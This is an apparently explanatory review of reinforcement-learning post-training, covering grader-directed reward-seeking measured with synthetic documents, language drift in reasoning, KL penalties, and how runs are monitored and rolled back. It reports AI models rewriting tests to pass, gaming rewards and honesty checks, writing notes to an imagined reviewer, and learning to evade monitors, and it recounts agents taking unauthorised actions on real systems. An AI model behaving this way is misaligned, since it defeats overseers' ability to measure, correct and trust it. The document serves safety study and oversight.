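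Reading the model's reasoning does not measure this tendency reliably, because a model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down. The researchers changed the belief instead. They trained two copies of a model on synthetic articles and textbooks about fictional preferences. In the first copy's documents, graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python, while another authority prefers ordinary loops. The second copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The measure is

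grader gap = share of comprehensions in the first copy − share in the second

If the first copy writes comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that follows the other authority has a negative gap. Reading a lot about comprehensions should affect both copies equally, leaving the gap unchanged.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to successive checkpoints of an RL run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and had no safety training. The gap in favour of the grader trended upwards from early to late checkpoints, while gaps between other authorities, such as the user and OpenAI's leadership, stayed comparatively flat and near zero. RL had therefore made the model more responsive to graders rather than to authority in general.

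The same method showed that good results on honesty tests can depend on a model's beliefs about what graders reward. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, but it could then finish the task only by using that tool. Whether the training documents described graders as rewarding honesty or task completion by any means affected the late checkpoint's honesty far more than the early checkpoint's. A high score from such a model may show only that it expects honesty to be rewarded.

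The researchers tested the measure on models with known dispositions. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to exploit its rewards. That version had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The gap changed far less in a similarly trained Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's view that this model had learned the habit less deeply. Reward-seeking is distinct from reward hacking, since a model may skip difficult tests out of a narrow habit without any concept of a grader, and a reward-seeker can behave well when it believes the grader rewards that.

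In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) independently repeated the procedure on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL with verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. The evidence for the upward trend therefore comes mainly from one run of one model, and RL with verifiable rewards does not always produce it.

The variety of training tasks could explain the difference. In *Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model, more diverse RL makes reward-seeking more likely, even when it is initially very unlikely. One intuition is that a trick specific to one environment earns reward only there, while attending to the grader can earn reward in every environment. No experiment has yet tested this by varying task diversity in the o3 or Olmo runs.

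Extended RL did change Olmo in a related way. The only difference between OLMo-3.1-32B-Think and its predecessor is about three more weeks of RL on the same data. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* finds that the newer model's outputs mention roughly twice as often that it may be taking a test. Recognising a test differs from seeking reward, but it can make a model look safer in tests than it is in use.

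### Forecasting which habits will grow

Trainers would like to know which habits a reward will amplify before they become common. The simplest formula comes from evolutionary biology, where the replicator equation describes how a trait spreads through a population. Let p be the share of rollouts with a trait, D the difference in average reward between rollouts with and without it, and η the strength of an update. If an update multiplies each rollout's probability by about 1 + ηA, where A is its advantage, the share changes by

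Δp ≈ η · p(1 − p) · D

A trait grows when it correlates with higher reward, even if it did not contribute to that reward. Growth is slow while the trait is rare. With η = 1 and D = 0.1, a trait present in 0.1% of rollouts takes about 23 updates to reach 1%, and about as many again to reach 10%. A trainer who occasionally samples a hundred responses will probably see no examples of the trait for most of that time.

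Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for quantitatively describing the training pressures that make traits more or less common. The researchers tested it across several RL pipelines. Arguments about how misaligned traits arise have so far been mostly qualitative, and the researchers want measurements that can settle them.

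The replicator formula alone does not explain how the goblin habit spread. The Nerdy reward did not apply to prompts without the Nerdy personality, so its contribution to D was zero there and the formula predicts no growth from it. The habit still grew on those prompts because of the shared weights. A forecast of spread therefore needs to measure how far an update on one kind of prompt changes behaviour on another, as well as which traits the reward selects.

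### Drift in the language of reasoning

When only the final answer earns reward, training can also change the written reasoning. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study how this reasoning departs from ordinary language. In one of their examples, a small Llama model trained on word problems confuses the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it. Reasoning that people cannot follow is harder to monitor.

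They define a policy's language drift as

LD(π) = average over prompts of KL(human language ‖ π)

where "human language" is an ideal distribution over the reasoning and answers that people would write. Nobody can compute this distribution, so the proofs only assume that it exists and stays fixed.

The first theorem is that drift can grow without limit during RL without lowering the expected reward. A policy that reasons in gibberish but answers correctly gets the same reward as one that reasons in clear English. The second is that drift has a finite limit under imitation training, because a model that made the examples' language too improbable would fit them worse. The third is that for any limit on drift, some larger limit allows a higher expected reward.

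The proofs use a very loose model of training, in which an RL run is any sequence of policies whose expected reward never falls, whether or not gradient updates could produce it. The reward is 1 for a matching final answer and 0 otherwise, with no KL penalty. Every possible text has a nonzero probability under the human distribution, the imitation data and every policy. The limit on imitation training depends on this last assumption and could be enormous in practice.

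Under the third theorem, greater accuracy also counts as drift, even if every sentence is still readable. Suppose human writers would get a problem right 60% of the time. A policy that writes the same kinds of reasoning but is right 99% of the time has a drift of 0.6 ln(0.6/0.99) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.01), or about 1.2 nats. At 99.9% accuracy the drift is 2.1 nats, and it keeps growing as errors become rarer.

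Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers, but argue that if a model correctly answers problems people mostly fail after giving humanlike but wrong reasoning, the meaning of that reasoning has changed. But a policy could also favour the rare human texts with correct reasoning. The theorem therefore proves that limiting this measure of drift limits reward, but not that reasoning has to become illegible for a model to improve.

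In their experiments, drift was greater under RL than under imitation when the task was new to the model and training could not just draw out a skill it already had. Separate runs from the same model on the same data also developed different ways of writing. There is some evidence that limiting drift can reduce performance. When DeepSeek's developers rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, readability improved but performance fell slightly.

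### Whether a KL penalty would have helped

No published experiment repeats the GPT-4o update or the Nerdy training with different KL penalties, and OpenAI's accounts of them do not give a value for β. Anthropic does not report such a comparison for its 80 environments either. The formula for the optimal policy still gives some idea of what a penalty could have done.

Suppose a creature word appears in 0.1% of the reference model's responses and adds 0.05 to the reward. Under the penalty, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of such a response by e^(0.05/β).

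| β | Factor | Share of responses with the word |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.11% |
| 0.05 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 0.01 | 148 | 13% |
| 0.005 | 22,000 | 96% |

A strong penalty would have kept the goblins rare under the Nerdy prompt, but it would also have limited gains in any other quality worth 0.05 points, including accuracy or clarity, to the same factor. Monitoring the total KL divergence would not have revealed the problem either, because a 175% rise from this starting point, the increase OpenAI measured after GPT-5.1, requires a divergence of only about 0.001 nats. *Controllable AI* (2026) says that KL anchors in general limit drift but do not repair a reward that a model can exploit.

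A KL penalty is more likely to help on ordinary prompts. The Nerdy reward did not apply to them, so the optimal policy under the penalty would not produce extra goblins there because of that reward. The extra goblins that did appear were a side effect of shared weights. A KL penalty on ordinary prompts would have opposed this side effect without giving up any Nerdy reward, but only if the training batches included such prompts. Training on the Nerdy reward with and without this penalty would test the idea directly and take little compute.

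Recycled data removes even this protection. GPT-5.5's imitation examples already contained creature words, so a reference copy made after that stage would probably have had the habit too. A penalty for moving away from that copy would then have helped to preserve the habit.

For GPT-4o, a penalty might have softened the change, but the reward would still have favoured the wrong behaviour. In the weighting example, the flattering answer's reward minus the candid one's rose from −0.14 to +0.02. At β = 0.05, that increase of 0.16 multiplies the odds of flattery at the optimum by about 25.

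Results from inoculation prompting suggest that distance from the starting model is also the wrong quantity to control in the cheating experiments. Models that learned to cheat behaved very differently outside the training tasks depending on how the prompt described the cheating, so a limit on this distance within the training tasks may be a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere.

The theoretical case for the KL penalty is strongest for language drift. Passages of reasoning that lead to the same answer earn the same reward, so the optimal policy under the penalty keeps their relative probabilities as in the reference model and does not favour a new way of writing. For rewards between 0 and 1, the policy's drift, by Sullivan and Koller's measure, can exceed the reference model's by at most 1/β nats per response. This limit is 20 nats at β = 0.05 and 1,000 at β = 0.001, and it does not apply to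 recipes that omit the penalty.

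## Watching a run, stopping it and rolling it back

No penalty or clipping rule prevents every failure, so someone has to watch the run and decide when to intervene. Many of the useful decisions come before training starts, because a trainer who has already set limits is less tempted to explain away a bad reading.

### Before the run

Verma's *What Broke & Why* recommends storing a manifest with every checkpoint. This small file lists the versions of the model and software, the random seeds, the dataset, the evaluation script and the settings of the KL penalty. It also contains a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the chat template, the fixed text that surrounds each prompt. If training and evaluation use different templates, the training reward can rise while held-out scores fall, which looks like over-optimisation. Comparing the two templates' hashes reveals the mismatch before the run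 starts.

The trainer should also sample the starting model on the training prompts. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) gives the expected variance of pass-or-fail rewards in a group of g responses as p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g, where p is the success rate. For groups of eight, this is 0.22 at a success rate of 50% but only 0.017 at 2%. At 2%, 85% of groups contain only wrong answers, and the model learns nothing from them. The paper also found that longer imitation training before RL led to a more severe loss of entropy during GRPO. It recommends measuring entropy before RL and again early in the run, because a single reading before RL can mislead.

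Loopholes in the reward are harder to assess in advance. *SimHack* (2026) defines the onset of reward hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled rollouts exploit the reward. In its coding experiments, models that hacked more often at the start did not necessarily reach this point sooner. A low rate of hacking in a pilot is therefore poor evidence that a long run will stay free of it.

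### What to log at each step

According to Verma, most failing runs show warning signs 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve breaks. The measures to plot are entropy, the average and spread of rewards, KL divergence from the reference, gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient) and the share of badly formatted outputs. Verma's starting limits are an entropy below 0.10 for about ten steps and a KL divergence above about 0.5. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets its KL alarm at 15. The two KL limits are comparable only if both are measured the same way, per token or per response, so it is safer to take limits from one's own earlier stable runs.

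The same screen should also show training-inference mismatch, the largest importance ratios and response length. In the 30-billion-parameter model that Dong and colleagues trained, the mismatch grew noticeably while entropy and gradient norm still looked normal. Entropy later collapsed in some of their runs and surged in others, so it needs both an upper and a lower limit.

Response length was an even earlier warning sign in the runs of Zhang, Li and colleagues. The average response tripled from about 1,000 tokens within a few steps, almost 200 steps before the 4-billion-parameter model collapsed. The number of passes through the data would not have predicted the collapse, since a model trained on a quarter of the dataset saw each problem four times as often but collapsed slightly later. Length also grows when a model is learning to reason in more depth, so a surge warrants a closer look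 but is not enough on its own to justify stopping the run.

### What to test at each checkpoint

Full tests can be too slow to run often. In Verma's runs with a search agent, one validation pass took about 68 minutes and one training step about 50 seconds. At that rate, validating every 50 steps would take longer than the training, while validating every 500 steps would add about 16% to the training time. But policies have learned to exploit planted flaws in as few as 68 steps, well within that longer interval. A reasonable compromise is to run a small, fixed set of prompts often and the full tests less often.

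The full tests should use a scorer that is not part of the reward, and should run the same script on the starting model for comparison. Verma recommends at least 500 examples. Someone should also read the responses with the highest rewards, since exploits are most likely to appear there.

Behaviour probes are prompts unrelated to the training task that test for behaviours such as flattery, refusals, honesty and shortcuts. Rarer behaviours take larger samples to detect. If a habit appears in 1% of responses, a sample of 100 responses has a 63% chance of containing at least one example, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance.

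A single check that finds no cheating does not prove that a run will stay free of it. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), models solving programming problems could earn reward by rewriting the tests. They tried this often at first, but their own solutions usually failed the rewritten tests, so they went back to solving the problems properly. A checkpoint from this middle part of the run would have appeared free of cheating. When solving the problems properly earned too little reward, the models returned to rewriting tests with a method that worked.

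Testing between rounds can also show that a run should be stopped before it breaks. The 30-billion-parameter run in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* broke in its fifth round, but its scores on agent tasks had already collapsed through the fourth round while its training reward climbed from 0.24 to 0.66.

### From sign to first response

A single bad reading should rarely end a run. Under Verma's rule, low entropy triggers a warning and a saved checkpoint, because some low-entropy runs are still improving. Low entropy stops the run only if the rewards have also lost their spread and the held-out score has stopped rising. Invalid numbers or exploding importance ratios stop it immediately.

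| Sign | Likely cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy score rises, held-out score stalls or falls | Over-optimisation, or different prompt templates | Compare templates, read the top-scoring responses, then stop and repair the reward |
| KL from the reference jumps | One oversized update, or a newly found exploit | Pause and read samples; roll back if the held-out score has fallen |
| KL falls after a jump, with almost no gradient | A broken policy drifting back under the penalty | Roll back to before the jump |
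| Entropy falls steadily | Useful sharpening, or clipping that holds back rare tokens | Check reward spread and held-out score before changing the clipping |
| Entropy rises sharply | Mostly failed rollouts, gibberish or mismatch | Read samples and check the success rate |
| Gradient norm spikes | A noisy batch or extreme importance ratios | Inspect the batch; lower the learning rate |
| Importance-ratio tails grow | Stale samples, or unfamiliar text after tool calls | Separate the data by context; use fresher samples |
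| Mismatch grows | Rounding differences that training amplifies | Lower the learning rate and cap the importance weights |
| Response length surges | Longer reasoning, padding or endless repetition | Check accuracy; prepare to lower the learning rate |
| A behaviour probe changes | A habit spreading from a rewarded task | Find the task that rewards it, then roll back |

The third row comes from that fifth round, which ended with a lower KL loss than any of the four earlier rounds. The gradient norm showed that the policy was broken, at about 0.004, compared with 0.16 to 0.30 in the earlier rounds.

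### A collapse at step 190

*R3L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) plots a GRPO run that started well and then collapsed. The task was ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household chores. The reward began to improve around step 100 and then levelled off near 0.4. The gradient norm passed 400 around step 190, and the KL divergence from the reference model passed 10 after step 200. Clipping eventually affected 30% of tokens.

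The stalled reward was the earliest sign, but a weak one. R3L, the researchers' own method, was still behind GRPO at that stage. Its reward rose sharply only after step 120 and eventually reached about 0.9, so someone comparing the two reward curves at step 110 would have wrongly stopped the R3L run.

The gradient norm spiked ten steps or a little more before the KL divergence reached 10. Both are extreme values, though, and the published figures don't settle which measure began to move first. A KL limit of 0.5 would have tripped before the divergence reached 10, possibly before the gradient spike.

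If the trainer had saved a checkpoint every 20 steps and stopped at step 190, the checkpoint from step 180 would have preserved a policy with a reward of about 0.4, and the computation used after step 190 would have been available for other work. Both would have been useful, but neither would have produced a good agent. Resuming from step 180 with the same settings would probably have led to the same plateau.

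Shi and colleagues attribute the failure to groups in which most attempts fail. The updates then mainly make wrong actions less likely without favouring any particular replacement, so probability spreads over the whole vocabulary. In a separate comparison, giving successful attempts up to three times their usual weight raised GRPO's final ALFWorld score from 0.720 to 0.807, and the full R3L method reached 0.928. GRPO's objective included a KL penalty and R3L's did not, so the penalty was not enough to prevent the drift and was not needed for stability.

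Chance may also have played a part. In another test, the researchers varied how many steps GRPO took between updates to the policy that generates rollouts. The runs with intervals of 1, 5 and 20 steps reached 0.72 to 0.74, while the run with an interval of 10 collapsed after peaking at 0.389. If staleness alone had caused the collapse, the run with an interval of 20 should have done even worse.

### Instability that starts after a tool call

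Training can become unstable in agents that use tools even when average metrics remain stable. Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes long runs in which loss, reward, entropy and average KL stayed stable while a small share of tokens, which came after tool calls, developed extreme probability ratios. A search result or an error message can put the model in a situation that its reference policy would seldom have reached, where the reference policy assigns low probability to what the model writes next. The ratio divides by this low probability, so a modest change in the policy can make the ratio very large.

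The noise in the gradient grows with the average of the squared ratio, which a few tokens can dominate. If 99% of tokens have a ratio of 1 and 1% have a ratio of 10, the average absolute log-ratio is only 0.023, but the average squared ratio is about 2, double what it would be if every token had a ratio of 1.

Microsoft therefore tracks the 95th percentile of the absolute log-ratio separately for text before and after tool calls. The separation is essential because a percentile over all tokens can miss extreme values concentrated in one part of the data. In the example, only 1% of all tokens are extreme, so the overall 95th percentile is zero. If those tokens all come after tool calls, and post-tool-call text makes up a tenth of the data, then 10% of the tokens in that text are extreme and its 95th percentile is 2.3.

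In a small reproduction with an open model, the extreme ratios again appeared first after tool calls, and restricting what the tools could return suppressed them. Effective sample size also fell, but Microsoft treats it as supporting evidence because it depends on the batch and the averaging window. Trainers often blame the optimiser for such failures, and the resulting fixes tend only to delay the collapse. The experiments support the advice to separate the data more strongly than they support any particular alarm level, because they were short and give no general threshold. Microsoft has released the diagnostics in an open-source toolkit, which Hugging Face has built into its TRL training library.

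### Choosing what to change

Lowering the learning rate suits a run whose updates point roughly the right way but are too noisy. An inequality from Zhang, Li and colleagues shows why. If the gradient estimate is right on average, one update improves the expected reward by at least

η(1 − Lη/2)G − (Lη²/2)V

where η is the learning rate, G the squared size of the true gradient, V the variance of the noise and L a limit on how sharply the objective curves. With L = 1, G = 1 and V = 4, a rate of 0.5 gives −0.125, so the update may do harm. Halving the rate gives +0.094, because the noise term shrinks with the square of the rate and the progress term roughly in proportion to it. The change is cheap and loses no work, but it has to come before the damage, and it only slows the learning of a bad reward.

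When there is a gap between proxy and held-out scores, the trainer needs to change the reward. Changing it mid-run works best while the exploit is still uncommon. Once nearly every response contains the exploit, even a repaired reward gives the policy little signal to stop, so the trainer also has to roll back to an earlier checkpoint.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends returning to the last clean checkpoint, doubling β and adding the exploit to the reward model's examples of bad answers. The last step matters most because it is the only one that changes the reward. In the three-answer example, doubling β from 0.05 to 0.1 cuts the exploit's share from 35% to 5%, but the exploit still earns the highest reward.

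After a numerical failure, a rollback may need to go back to a checkpoint from well before the first visible symptom. Dong and colleagues conclude that the feedback between mismatch and distorted token weights often makes instability irreversible. A checkpoint from just before the reward fell may therefore already be heading for collapse.

If the fault is older than every checkpoint, as with a wrong chat template or a habit in the imitation data, the remaining choice is to restart. Restarting is also the cleanest way to test a diagnosis, if the trainer changes one thing at a time. Verma went through six versions of a run that trained a 14-billion-parameter model to fix software bugs. In the first, entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in 30 steps. The second added selective clipping and a small KL penalty, which stopped the fall, but the reward signal became stable only in the fourth, after changes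 to how the loss averaged tokens and to partial credit. The sixth was stable and then levelled off, which Verma attributes to a task too hard for the model. Notes on each version help the trainer distinguish a fix that failed from one that worked but exposed the next problem.

### Why late discovery is expensive

Rolling back discards everything the model learned after the chosen checkpoint, including useful skills. If a bad habit begins at step 400 and the trainer notices at step 450, rolling back to step 400 loses 50 steps of training. If the trainer doesn't notice until step 1,000, it loses 600 steps, and the trainer also has to spend time finding out when the habit began.

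Rolling back also requires a checkpoint saved before the problem began. To stop disks filling up, Verma keeps only the latest two checkpoints on the training machine and copies them to other storage. With a checkpoint every 50 steps, both are less than 100 steps old, so a habit that took 600 steps to notice would be in both, and the rollback would need one of the older copies.

With sixteen saved checkpoints, a trainer can find where a habit started in about four tests by repeatedly halving the range. This works only if the habit persists once it starts. In a run like those in *From Rebound to Remedy*, the trainer could end up choosing a checkpoint from the honest middle phase, after the model had already learned much of what it needed to cheat.

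### Three days of Mythos Preview

In February 2026, Anthropic rolled back three days of RL on its Claude Mythos Preview model. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. This habit came from some training environments that mentioned a reviewer, and it had spread to tasks that didn't. The model was also exploiting a reward for honesty by adding too many caveats.

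Someone monitoring only gradients and entropy would have had no reason to intervene, because neither habit is a collapse. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from before the model learned the behaviour and changed the environments so that it would not learn it again. Lowering the learning rate would have left both habits in place, and fixing only the environments would have relied on further training to remove them. Anthropic does not say how much computation the three days represented, or how it established that the earlier checkpoint was free of the behaviour.

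Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model, tended to hack its rewards, and Anthropic did not detect this until late in training. The company then began building monitoring tools, first a handful of classifiers and eventually an automated review of every environment before and during a run.

### The April freeze

By spring 2026 that system could not keep up, because Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them and a person had to decide each flagged case. The company had also discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that one technical error exposed about 8% of the reasoning to the reward function in Mythos, and that the same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Because the error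 went unnoticed across three models, rolling a run back a few days would not have fixed it.

In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production RL environments for about a month. It rebuilt the underlying software and introduced a specification that every reward and environment had to meet. The teams responsible for the environments used the time to test and repair them. Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix for faults including exploitable rewards, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Each repaired environment needed a new certification before it could return to training.

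In some cases the automated monitors correctly flagged a flawed environment, but human reviewers dismissed the flag as a false alarm, so the environment stayed in training longer. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. Logging dismissed flags and having a second reviewer check a sample of them would show how often reviewers wrongly dismiss them.

That summer, after Claude models had taken unauthorised actions on real computer systems, Anthropic paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks in August. Its new monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and pause the model automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that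 such pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed predictable, verifiable limits on its pace instead of ad hoc decisions.

### What the monitoring misses

Alarms that compare each reading only with recent ones can miss slow changes. If the frequency of a behaviour grows by 0.1% of its current value at each step, no single step looks unusual, but after 1,000 steps the behaviour is 2.7 times as common. Comparing each checkpoint with the starting model, as well as with the previous checkpoint, makes this growth visible.

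A probe can also detect only what its designer thought of. The GPT-4o update did not have to pass a test for flattery, and nobody was counting mentions of goblins when that habit began. A designer would have been just as unlikely to test for notes to an imaginary reviewer. A broader check is to compare samples from the starting model and the current one without deciding in advance what to look for, for instance by listing the words and phrases whose frequency has changed most. Such a list would probably have revealed the goblin habit, but it would miss a change in judgement that didn't affect vocabulary.

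Monitoring can become less reliable if it affects the reward, because the model can learn to evade it. Penalties on written reasoning carry the same risk. When Anthropic added a classifier to detect attempts to escape its training environments, it modified the classifier to avoid giving the model a reason to evade it. In its later assessment of the summer's incidents, Anthropic wrote that reliably finding the most worrying behaviours before release remains difficult, and that monitoring gets harder as models advance.
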